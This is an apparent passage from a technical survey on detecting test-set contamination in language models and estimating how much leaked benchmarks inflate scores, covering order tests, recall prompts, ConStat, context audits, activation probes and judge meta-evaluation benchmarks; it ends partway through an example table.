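For many benchmarks, a known false positive rate is available from the file itself, because the order of the items has no meaning. Oren, Meister and colleagues used this fact in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023). A model that has never trained on the file has no reason to assign a higher probability to the published order than to any other. A model that has trained on it may have learned which item follows which. The researcher joins all the items into one long text,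 computes its log probability, and does the same for m random shuffles:

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model gives the published order a higher probability than all 99 random shuffles, p = (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. If the model had not seen the benchmark, each of the 100 orders would be equally likely to rank first, so this result would occur on average once in 100 tests. If the benchmark's makers shuffled the items before publication, the test also meets the condition set by Zhang and colleagues, who show that a random choice made in advance gives a valid false positive rate.

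With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01. To reach smaller values with a reasonable amount of computation, Oren and colleagues also split the file into 50 blocks of neighbouring items and shuffled the items within each block. For every block, they subtracted the average log probability of the shuffles from that of the published order. They then used a t-test to check whether the average difference was above zero.

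They tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on 20 billion tokens with ten test sets mixed in. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. For 1,000 items of MNLI, a test of logical relations between sentences, ten copies gave p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹. In a further experiment, the threshold for detection was around four copies.

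Oren and colleagues found little contamination in public models. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B showed mild signs of exposure to MMLU. Mistral 7B also had p = 0.001 on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, but they ran dozens of statistical tests, so one such value could easily occur by chance.

The method can also give false positives when items are not in random order, as it did with MMLU. It flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for BioMedLM, which had trained only on medical literature. Neither model could have trained on the test, so Oren and colleagues left those files out.

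The same caution applies to *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which used the order test on multilingual benchmarks. It reported contamination, at a threshold of p = 0.001, in every open model it tested except the base version of Gemma. One benchmark, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. A file that keeps those questions together is not in random order, so the XQuAD result is convincing only if the researchers shuffled whole passages.

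A positive result on a properly shuffled file is strong evidence that the model trained on the items in their published order, but it does not establish that this raised the model's score. A negative result does not rule out contamination, because the test cannot detect paraphrases, reordered copies or items scattered across separate documents.

### Completion and recall prompts

Major providers increasingly restrict access to token probabilities, as Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues note in *Uncovering the Tells* (2026). The simplest test that needs only the model's text output is to ask it for the test material. Shi and colleagues describe two early versions. In the first, Sainz and colleagues gave ChatGPT the name of a dataset and asked for examples, some of which it returned word for word. In the second, Golchin and Surdeanu also supplied part of an item and asked for the rest. Deng and colleagues,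 whose method Braun summarises in *Excess Separability* (2026), hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and had the model fill it in. A wrong option is a good choice because a capable model can often work out the right answer but rarely the exact wording of a wrong one. OpenAI has used prompts that ask for recall to check SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, for contamination.

A match is convincing when neither chance nor skill can explain it. Zhang and colleagues cite three rules of thumb: the recovered text should be long (about 50 tokens), it should be hard to predict, and the prompt should be short or random-looking, so that the model cannot copy the answer from it. A brief summary of a football result is too short, and anyone who has read the article could guess most of it.

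Recalled facts are weaker evidence than recalled wording. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it could have learned the plots from Wikipedia. Similarly, a model that correctly states that SummEval has 1,600 summaries and four rating scales may have trained on the paper but not the dataset.

A model's failure to complete a passage is little evidence that the passage was absent from its training data. Developers' later training makes models less likely to recite text, and a model can benefit from a passage without being able to reproduce it. Lau and colleagues gave open models the first 50 tokens of a document and measured how much of the next 50 the models reproduced. When they used this measure to distinguish datasets in the training data from new ones, the average AUC was 0.73.

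### Reworded items and ConStat

Researchers can also look for suspiciously high scores instead of memorised wording. The simplest way is to reword every item without changing its meaning and test the model again. A drop suggests that the original score depended on the exact wording. But rewording can make items harder, which can lower the score even without contamination, and a model trained on reworded copies may show no drop.

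ConStat (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses other models to account for differences in difficulty. The researcher picks a comparison benchmark, which can contain reworded items, new items that an LLM has written in the same style, or a different test of the same skill. The researcher then runs about 20 reference models on both benchmarks and fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the comparison. If the comparison benchmark is harder, the reference models score lower on it too, so the curve accounts for the difference.

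Dekoninck and colleagues give an example in which a model scores 60% on the comparison benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the original, but the model scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Resampling both the items and the reference models gives p = 0.0001.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had deliberately contaminated. Using new items of the same type, ConStat detected 98.4% of them. Using reworded items, it detected 89.1% of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording. Min-K% detected 70.5% and 84.8% of these two groups, respectively, even though the researchers had tuned its threshold on clean items that a real auditor would not have.

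Among the reference models, new items of the same type as the originals exposed two problems, while reworded items exposed none. Mistral 7B scored 8.3 points above its predicted score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Llama 3 70B scored 7.6 points above its predicted score on ARC.

Using a different benchmark for comparison is riskier. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its result on MathQA, another maths test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from the format, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning while MathQA requires a single-token answer.

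ConStat detects whether a model does better on a benchmark than expected from its results on similar material. A positive result does not establish the cause, so it does not prove that the model was exposed to the test data. If a leak has raised every model's score by a similar amount, the method will not detect it. It is also unreliable for the LLM that wrote the new items, since that model probably finds them easier than other models do.

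### How context changes a prediction

The audit that Lau and colleagues published in November 2026 needs only one token of output per query. The researcher gives the model the beginning of a document from the suspect dataset and checks whether it predicts the next token correctly. The researcher then repeats the query with excerpts from three similar documents in that dataset placed before it. If the text is new to the model, the excerpts usually help because they show it the style and vocabulary. If the model has memorised the text, they tend to interfere, and it gets some tokens wrong that it would have got right without them. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that changed for the worse.

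Lau and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia 410M, a small open model. On a patent text from its training data, the excerpts corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. On a patent from 2025, the excerpts corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09.

Only about 10% of positions change, so random checks waste most of their queries. Lau and colleagues check 16 positions per document, chosen from tokens that the document and the excerpts share in the same order. With 100 documents and two queries per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 queries. Random selection would need about three times as many for the same accuracy.

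On 11 open models with known training data, the method distinguished datasets the models had been trained on from new ones with an average AUC of 0.952. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 89.3% of the training datasets. Two other text-only methods had AUCs of 0.67 and 0.56, and Min-K%, which uses token probabilities, had an AUC of 0.60.

The new datasets all date from after the models' training data, so this experiment has a problem similar to WikiMIA's. Lau and colleagues argue that a change of date or subject can hardly explain why helpful context would make predictions worse. Their argument is plausible, but the experiment still needs a control group from the same source and period.

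Later training, including reinforcement learning, can weaken these signals. The audit still worked fairly well after two common forms of such training, fine-tuning on example answers and training on human preferences. Its AUC stayed about the same or rose for four of the five open models and fell from 0.91 to 0.86 for OLMo 7B.

The method did much worse on commercial-scale models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token about 1% of the time. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models showed no clear difference between likely training data and controls from 2026. MMLU has been public for years, yet its questions scored no higher than the controls on any of the five models.

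Lau and colleagues explain that strong models already predict most tokens in familiar kinds of text, so the context can change few predictions. The audit also requires writing the start of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow for their newer models. The best text-only audit currently works on old open models but not on the models whose scores people most want to check.

### Probing internal activations

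Anyone who has a model's weights can also record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing a text. If exposure to a test item leaves a trace in the activations, a probe might find it. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to separate two groups by their activations, here the suspect test items and reference items that the model has not trained on. Braun reports that a probe by Liu and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.70 on WikiMIA. But on a model that Oren and colleagues had contaminated on purpose, where the two groups did not differ in date, its AUC was only 0.54 for items included once and 0.52 for items included twice.

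The probe will use any difference between the groups, so Braun's study of August 2026 added four controls for differences unrelated to exposure:

- A blind classifier tries to separate the groups by their surface features. It was right about 86% of the time on WikiMIA, so Braun refused to give a verdict there. On the Pile's training and validation texts it was right about half the time, as it should be.
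- The probe uses only the question and not the answer. Otherwise it might detect that the model can answer the question, which is possible without any leak.
- A placebo test splits the reference items into two groups and probes those. Neither group has leaked, so whatever separates them is a matter of wording, and Braun subtracts it layer by layer.
- Shuffling the group labels and refitting the probe many times shows how large a result can arise by chance.

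Simpler versions are unreliable. In simulations without contamination, one earlier design produced false positives in between 3% and 99% of cases, depending only on how many surface features the analyst included.

With all the controls in place, Braun found no contamination in four comparisons within the Pile. The more revealing test used models that Oren and colleagues had trained on 7 or 50 copies of randomly selected items from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Because the selection was random, the items left out make an ideal reference group. Braun tested each model with short and long extracts of the items. Only one of the four results was significant (p = 0.0075), and it came from the model trained on 7 copies, although 50 copies should leave a stronger trace. Braun then repeated the placebo test with different random splits and found that the correction varied more than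 the chance results did. After allowing for that, p rose to 0.0745.

The probe therefore detected nothing in models that were certainly contaminated, so a negative result from an activation probe is currently no reason to trust a benchmark. By contrast, in Oren and colleagues' own experiment, the order test gave a p-value too small for their software to distinguish from zero when the training data contained 50 copies of PIQA.

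### LLM judges and the benchmarks that test them

None of these detection studies tested whether LLM judges can recall the stored outputs or human ratings in SummEval, Topical-Chat or the WMT translation data. They mainly examined question answering, maths, code and general web text. The reasons to suspect contamination are still that the files are public and that Balloccu and colleagues found researchers had pasted nearly all of SummEval into ChatGPT.

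To test directly whether the judge has seen the stored summaries, a tester could give it an article and the first half of an old system's summary, then ask for the rest. Summaries with strange errors are the most useful, because a current model is unlikely to produce "camera camera camera" on its own. SummEval quotes that example, so the tester should choose errors that nobody has quoted. Running the same test on BART's unpublished summaries of other articles would show how often the judge gets such continuations right without having seen them.

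The ratings are harder to test, because a good judge can match them without remembering anything. Guessing also works well for consistency, where a judge that always answered 5 would match all three experts on 82% of the summaries. One solution is to name the article and the system and ask for the scores without showing either text, so that the judge has nothing to assess. It should still have to do better than guessing each system's average rating, since the averages are in the paper. Even if it fails, the ratings may have leaked, because the judge might recall a score only when it is shown the summary.

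The order test would have little power here. A tester must keep all the texts for one article or conversation together, which leaves only 100 units to shuffle in SummEval and 60 in Topical-Chat. The smallest set in Oren and colleagues' main experiment had 500 items. In WMT data, sentences from the same document often follow one another, so the tester must shuffle whole documents.

ConStat could in principle compare judges, using their correlation with human ratings as the score. That would require a second set of rated summaries and a varied group of other judges. If the second set came from newer systems, all the judges' correlations would probably be lower on it, and the fitted curve would allow for this.

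### What each result allows

The error rates in the table apply only to models and data like those in the experiments.

| Method | Access needed | Error rates | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-K% and Min-K%++ | Token probabilities | Min-K%: AUC 0.72 on WikiMIA, where dates alone do better. Most such methods are near chance with fair controls | The text is unusually predictable for this model, which is grounds for suspicion at most |
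| Order test | Token probabilities | False positives stay at the chosen level if the published order is random. Misses single copies, detects from about four | The model trained on the items in their published order |
| Completion and recall prompts | Text output | No general false positive rate. AUC 0.73 for whole datasets | A long, unpredictable match shows exposure to that text. A failure shows almost nothing |
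| Reworded items with ConStat | Scores of the suspect and about 20 other models | Missed 11% of models trained on the original wording, at a 5% significance level | The score depends partly on exact wording |
| New items with ConStat | The same | Missed 1.6% of deliberately contaminated models, at a 5% significance level | The score is inflated relative to other models, for whatever reason |
| Context audit (*Uncovering the Tells*) | Text output, with control over the start of the reply | Missed 11% of training datasets at 5% false positives on open models. No clear results on five commercial-scale models | The dataset resembles the training data of an older open model |
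| Activation probe | Model weights | Missed known contamination at 7 and 50 copies | None so far |

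## Measuring how far contamination raises a score

Even clear evidence that a model trained on a test leaves open how many points it gained. The quantity to estimate is inflation, the part of the score that comes from exposure and does not carry over to unseen material. A researcher can take the gap between the suspect model's scores on the old, exposed test set and on a new one, then subtract the same gap for a clean model. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences estimate:

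inflation = (suspect's old score − suspect's new score) − (clean model's old score − clean model's new score)

Here is an invented example.

| Model | Old test set | New test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 48 | 36 | 12 |
| Clean | 34 | 32 | 2 |

The clean model did not benefit from a leak, so its 2-point gap suggests that the new set is slightly harder. Subtracting that gap from the suspect model's 12-point gap leaves (48 − 36) − (34 − 32) = 10 points of inflation.

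An estimate built from four scores is noisy. If each score is the percentage of 500 items that a model got right, the standard error of the 10-point estimate is about 4.3 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 18. Using four times as many items would halve the standard error.

### Finding a fair comparison

The calculation assumes that both models would have lost the same number of points on the new set if neither had seen the old one, which can easily be wrong. Suppose the new articles are longer, and the suspect model handles long articles so badly that it would have lost 8 points anyway. Its true inflation is then only 4 points. If the supposedly clean model was also exposed to the old set, the calculation underestimates the inflation instead. For example, if 3 of the clean model's 34 points came from exposure, its real gap is −1, and the suspect model's inflation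 is 13 points.

Differences in difficulty between test sets can be as large as the effect of a leak. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) used reworded items as the new test set. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the best ending for a short passage, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items because rewording the endings had made the items harder for every model. Without a correction, this gap would have looked like widespread contamination. After subtracting a clean model's gap, Xiao and Cheng found an average effect of 18.7 points in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test sets, and −1.2 points in models trained only on the legitimate training data. The effect was −9.1 points in models trained on the reworded items, because for them the "new" set was the leaked one.

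It helps to choose a clean model of similar ability, because a much weaker or stronger one might have a different gap. This is why Dekoninck and colleagues fit ConStat's curve through about 20 models instead of relying on one.

Clean models are also scarce. Xiao and Cheng treated a model as clean if it was older than the benchmark. Among 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no clean model. A larger collection of 69 models contained a few, but they were old and weak. The estimated effect of contamination on scores for the maths test GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how Xiao and Cheng averaged the items.

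The assumption is even harder to defend when the scores are an LLM judge's correlations on an old and a new meta-evaluation benchmark. If the new outputs are harder to rank, a weak judge may lose more correlation than a strong one.

### Leaked translations

Researchers who train their own models can train the same model with and without the leak instead of searching for a clean one. Kocyigit and colleagues did this for translation, after removing the test examples that their 8-gram search had matched. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens of web text and translations. They then resumed training from saved checkpoints with test examples from WMT23, the 2023 competition, mixed in. They tried 42 versions of the leak for each model size. Starting from checkpoints halved the computation and gave the clean and contaminated models the same starting point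 and data order.

Leaking each source text and its reference translation into the training data raised BLEU on WMT23 by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much. But training on good translations can also make a model translate better, so part of the gain could be real improvement. To separate real improvement from inflated scores, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested the models on texts from the 2024 competition, which they had not leaked.

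The table shows this calculation for English to Ukrainian, using their scores when the leak came 90% of the way through training. Subtracting the gain on fresh texts from the gain on exposed texts gives the same result as the formula above.

| Model | Copies of the test | BLEU gain on WMT23 (exposed) | BLEU gain on WMT24 (fresh) | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 0.65 | 0.91 | −0.26 |
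| 1 billion | 10 | 3.25 | 1.21 | 2.04 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 5.89 | 1.51 | 4.38 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 2.35 | 1.89 | 0.46 |
| 8 billion | 10 | 9.62 | 2.98 | 6.64 |
| 8 billion | 100 | 18.34 | 2.93 | 15.41 |

With one copy, most of the larger model's gain carried over to new texts. Further copies added almost nothing on WMT24 but a great deal on WMT23. Kocyigit and colleagues trained each version only once, and scores for individual language pairs varied between checkpoints, so differences of half a point mean little. The large effects appeared on MetricX as well as BLEU. MetricX is a trained evaluator that gives lower scores to better translations, and 100 copies improved the larger model's English–Ukrainian result from 5.27 to 2.76.

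Leaking only one side of each pair had small and inconsistent effects. For the same language pair and model, BLEU rose from 21.96 to 22.18 with 100 copies of the English sources and to 24.02 with 100 copies of the Ukrainian references. A leak can still raise scores when the two sides are in different files. When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted both sides as unconnected texts, scores rose more than with the references alone, but less than with matched pairs in the test's format.

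The timing of the leak also affected scores. In the German–English test with 100 copies, an early leak raised the larger model's score to about 70 BLEU, but the score fell to about 40 over roughly the next 100,000 training steps. The clean model finished at 33.6, and a model exposed to the leak late in training finished at 47.6. Copies spread evenly through training usually produced the largest final gain. This pattern is also the most realistic, because developers normally shuffle their data.

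A model needs some knowledge of a language to benefit from leaked test data in it. Kocyigit and colleagues leaked test pairs in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, which they had deliberately left out of the rest of the training data. Even with 100 copies, BLEU stayed below 2, about where it had been. But greater skill does not always mean more inflation. Among the languages the models did know, leaks helped more when translating out of English than into it, although the models were weaker in that direction.

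Evidence about summaries comes from a much smaller model, GPT-2 Large. Palavalli and colleagues gave it extra training on test articles with their reference summaries, then fine-tuned it on the normal training portion. Its ROUGE scores were usually higher than after fine-tuning alone. But another copy of the model improved about as much after extra training on other articles and summaries from the same datasets, including CNN/DailyMail, so most of the gain came from additional training on the task. Fine-tuning the model directly on the test portion raised scores well above those of either copy.

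### Memorised maths solutions

Contamination had a much more abrupt effect in experiments with maths problems. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had to write out a solution, and a program checked the final answer.

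With up to 10 copies of the test set in their training data, the models did about as badly as clean ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. That is very heavy contamination. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest model's.

Schaeffer and colleagues then changed either the wording of the problems or their numbers. Accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, so virtually the whole gain was inflation. But models this small can solve almost no competition problems, so they had little real skill that training on the leaked solutions could have improved.

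The leak affected the models' predictions long before it affected their answers. Schaeffer and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens of the correct solution. For each number of copies, they fitted a curve relating loss to the amount of computation used in training:

loss = E + C₀ × computation^(−α)

E is the loss that the curve approaches as computation grows without limit. With clean data it was 3.594, equivalent to a typical probability of about 3% per token. Nearly all the models trained on at least one copy already had a lower loss than this. With 316 copies, E fell to 0.035, or about 97% per token. The limit for clean data is extrapolated from five small models, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the best that unlimited computation could achieve. Still, the result means that a single copy can clearly affect a model's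 probabilities without raising its score.

### Why long answers behave differently

A model can answer a multiple-choice question by giving the right option a higher probability than a few others, so a slight memory of the answer may be enough. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted multiple-choice questions into the training data of similarly small models, also using 20 tokens per parameter. With four copies of each question in its training data, a model with 774 million parameters answered 65% of the leaked questions correctly, compared with 49% of others from the same benchmarks. On MATH, ten copies made almost no difference.

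A model must get every token right to recite a memorised solution. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a model that picks tokens according to their probabilities will recite a 100-token solution correctly 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

The sampling temperature controls how random these picks are. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so it always picks a memorised token with a probability of 0.99. At temperature 1 it picks each token with the probability it assigned to that token. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. At temperature 1, models that had trained on 1,000 copies scored about a fortieth as much as at temperature 0, level with clean models. Models with 10 copies or fewer lost only about half of their already tiny scores.

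Raising the temperature reduced accuracy more on longer solutions. After the largest model had trained on 316 copies of the test data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 removed about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

A model often becomes more certain as it gets further into a memorised text. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a formula for the loss at token t, E + A × t^(−α), where E is now the part of the loss that remains however far the model gets. From it they derive the chance of reciting T tokens without a mistake:

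P(T) ≈ exp(−E × (T − 1) − A × (T^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α))

The table applies the formula to invented values.

| Values | 100 tokens | 1,600 tokens | As the text gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.01, A = 0 | 37% | under 0.001% | The chance falls exponentially |
| E = 0, A = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 17% | 0.04% | It falls more slowly, but still towards zero |
| E = 0, A = 0.1, α = 2 | 91% | 90% | It levels off |

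Only heavily contaminated models reach the last pattern, in which certainty grows fast enough for a model to recite a solution of any length. Raising the temperature can return them to the pattern above it.

Translation and summarisation fall somewhere between multiple choice and maths, because BLEU and ROUGE give credit for partial recall, while half a maths solution usually gets none. This probably helps explain why translation scores rose gradually as the number of copies increased from 1 to 100, while MATH scores jumped, although the translation models were also much larger.

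The results also suggest an easy check. A tester can run the model at temperature 0 and again at temperature 1, then compare the drop in score with that of a clean model. A much larger drop would be a reason to suspect recitation. The drop would not measure how much contamination raised the score, because random sampling also spoils answers that the model worked out for itself.

### Leaked answers that survive rewording

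*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) estimated the effect of exposure without a second test set. It used 2,048 small programming tasks in SQL or Python, each with one missing value and four candidates. An invented registry determined which candidate was correct, so a model that had not seen the answer could only guess.

For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. One adapter trained on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the remaining half. Each could therefore serve as the clean comparison for the tasks that only the other had seen:

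effect of exposure = average over tasks of (accuracy with the adapter that saw the answer − accuracy with the other adapter)

Both adapters attempt exactly the same task, so this estimate needs no assumption about equal difficulty.

| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | With exposure | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
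| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

All four effects were statistically significant. They remained between 3.2 and 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and between 2.8 and 5.6 points when Singh also renamed the tables and data fields.

On MATH, by contrast, rewording had eliminated the gains. The results probably differ because the models had to remember different things. Singh's reworded tasks kept the code that identified the registry entry, so a model could answer by remembering the one value linked to that code. The MATH models had to recite a whole solution, with the original problem as their cue. A reworded test can therefore expose recited text but miss a leaked short answer. An LLM judge that gives ratings from 1 to 5 also produces short answers, so leaked ratings could plausibly help it even after a tester rewords the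 instructions, though neither experiment tested this.

The size of Singh's effects depends heavily on the set-up. Singh trained each adapter on every answer 32 times in each of two formats, then applied the adapters at between 28% and 44% of full strength. Singh trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks, so the confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs. The results are strong evidence that exposure caused the gains, but they don't justify subtracting 3 or 10 points from a real model's score.

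### Dilution and forgetting

The effect of a leak also depends on how much other text the model trains on. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same test items and other passages into collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each. Models trained on the larger collection memorised the insertions less well. The number of times a test item was leaked is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the amount of training data. In separate runs, they found that models could forget material that appeared only early in training.

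Bordt and colleagues studied this forgetting by leaking questions up to 144 times to a model with 124 million parameters, then continuing its training on fresh text. After five times the standard 20 tokens per parameter, the model did no better on the leaked questions than on the others. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of adding fresh text, some of the advantage remained.

They also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, by inserting four copies of four multiple-choice benchmarks partway through its training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA, and nothing measurable remained on the other two.

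Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. The share of an early update that is still directly present after many steps is

remaining share = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₙλ)

where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the weight decay. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula implies. Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These are rough estimates, since early data can also influence a model through everything it learns afterwards.

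Schaeffer and colleagues also found dilution on MATH. They trained models on up to 16 times the standard amount of text without adding copies of the test. With more text, loss on the test solutions fell for clean models but rose for heavily contaminated ones. They measured this effect in loss, which does not translate directly into benchmark points.

### Fine-tuning after the leak

The effect of a leak on scores can fade during training and return after further training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four existing models, with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters, on another 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of GSM8K and the coding test MBPP in the first 2 billion tokens, and by the end of the run the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. They then trained both versions on the portions of the benchmarks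 meant for training. In almost every case, the contaminated model then scored more than 2 points higher than the clean one, and the largest gap was 4 points.

Kocyigit and Yildirim estimated inflation with the difference-in-differences formula, using GSMPlus, an altered version of GSM8K, as the fresh test. After fine-tuning on example solutions, the contaminated models had an advantage only on GSM8K, which points to inflation. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, they also had an advantage on GSMPlus, though a smaller one. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest this could be real improvement, but GSMPlus is so closely related to GSM8K that the leak may have helped on both.

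These gaps are small for a test of this size. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the difference between two mid-range scores has a 95% margin of error of 3 to 4 points if the scores are treated as independent. The similar pattern across models is more convincing than any single gap.

Schaeffer and colleagues' fine-tuning results seem to differ from Kocyigit and Yildirim's partly because they compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared contaminated models with clean ones afterwards. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, fine-tuning on MATH's training set lowered the test loss for models with fewer than 10 copies of the test, made no difference at 10, and raised the loss above that. Five copies is within the range where fine-tuning helped in both studies. The heavily contaminated MATH models had memorized entire solutions, which they forgot during fine-tuning.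 They also learned some mathematics, since their predictions improved in most cases on problems with changed numbers.

When test data leaks into fine-tuning, little later training follows to dilute it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) added three copies of six reasoning benchmarks to the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. Some of that 10.8-point difference may be real improvement, since the comparison has no fresh test set to rule that out.

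### Models far larger than those in the experiments

These experiments tested leaks during pretraining in models of up to 8 billion parameters and leaks during fine-tuning in models of up to 31 billion. The results are hard to extend to much larger models, because larger models gain more from the same leak but developers usually train them on more text, which dilutes the leak.

The balance between the two is uncertain. Bordt and colleagues found that OLMo-7B needed about 5.9 times as many tokens as OLMo-1B to forget a leak to the same degree, which matches the ratio of their sizes. Llama 3 405B is about 59 times as large as OLMo-7B but was trained on only about six times as many tokens (15 trillion). If the same pattern held at that size, Llama 3 405B would forget less of its training data than OLMo-7B. The weight-decay estimates of 10% and 40% also suggest this, so a leak can't be dismissed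 just because the training set is huge.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta found high contamination and large estimated gains on HellaSwag and PIQA, reaching 14 and 8 points according to Bordt and colleagues. On MATH and the question-answering set SQuAD, Meta found a lot of overlap but no gain. This fits the idea that multiple-choice tests are easier to inflate than tests that require long answers. But Meta compared the score on unmatched items with the score on the whole benchmark, so differences in difficulty could account for part of the result.

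Inflation also does not necessarily change how models rank. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, first with the original items and then with reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written items, the correlation was 0.972. A ranking changes when contamination has raised one model's score much more than the others'. On GSM8K, a model deliberately trained on the test fell 17 places when Xiao and Cheng scored it on reworded items.

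None of these models had the reasoning skill of current leading systems. A system that would score 95% without a leak can gain at most 5 points from one, but it might learn more from a leaked solution than a small model that can only recite it. Current systems also go through far more reinforcement learning than the models in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment. The published effects can help judge which leaks are likely to be serious, but estimating score inflation in a particular large model requires testing that model on fresh material.

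## Checking whether the scored systems are too old

A meta-evaluation benchmark that passes every contamination check can still be misleading if its stored outputs come from outdated systems. Checking for this requires the benchmark's own files and, for older benchmarks, some newly rated texts, but not training data or model weights.

### Testing evaluators on each generation separately

If a benchmark holds outputs from several generations of systems, a tester can compare the evaluators on each one:

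1. List every system behind the stored outputs, with its release date and type.
2. Sort the systems into generations before computing any results, so that the results cannot influence where the boundaries fall.
3. Within each generation, compute every evaluator's agreement with the human ratings, using the same measure throughout and adding a confidence interval.
4. Rank the evaluators within each generation and compare the rankings.

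The last step matters most to someone choosing an evaluator. If every evaluator scores ten points lower on newer outputs, the old benchmark overstates how good they all are, but its top-ranked evaluator is still the best. If the order changes, someone relying on the old benchmark may choose a worse evaluator.

The check should use the systems' dates, since a new benchmark can contain outputs from old systems. For recent models, a useful source is the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) of Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. The changelog gives the day each model joined a leaderboard. In the last week of September 2026 alone, the additions included GPT 6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the newest systems in a benchmark can be out of date within months.

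A system's type matters as well as its age. Extractive summarisers copy whole sentences from the article, while abstractive ones write their own. If all the old systems are extractive and all the new ones abstractive, any difference between the two groups could be due to either age or type.

Input-level correlations are unstable when each input has only a few outputs. With three summaries per article and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A tester then needs many articles, or can instead count how often the evaluator ranks a pair of summaries in the same order as people did.

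A tester cannot run this check with SummEval or the Topical-Chat ratings alone, because neither contains outputs from current systems. The tester has to add such outputs and have people rate them on the same scales.

### Why evaluators do better on old outputs

Old systems made obvious errors, such as repeating a phrase or answering off topic. An evaluator can catch many of these from surface features without comparing facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small classifier on features such as word overlap to predict whether people had judged a summary accurate. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right about it and hard if the classifier was confidently wrong. All six evaluators they tested did best on the easy summaries. Two of the older ones, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv, did much worse on the rest.

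The other reason is statistical. When systems differ widely in quality, even a rough evaluator ranks most of them correctly. The example below has eight invented systems and an evaluator whose errors are the same size on the new and the old ones.

| System | Mean human rating | Evaluator's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New A | 4.6 | 4.4 | −0.2 |
| New B | 4.5 | 4.6 | +0.1 |
| New C | 4.4 | 4.3 | −0.1 |
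| New D | 4.3 | 4.5 | +0.2 |
| Old E | 3.4 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Old F | 2.8 | 2.9 | +0.1 |
| Old G | 2.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Old H | 1.5 | 1.7 | +0.2 |

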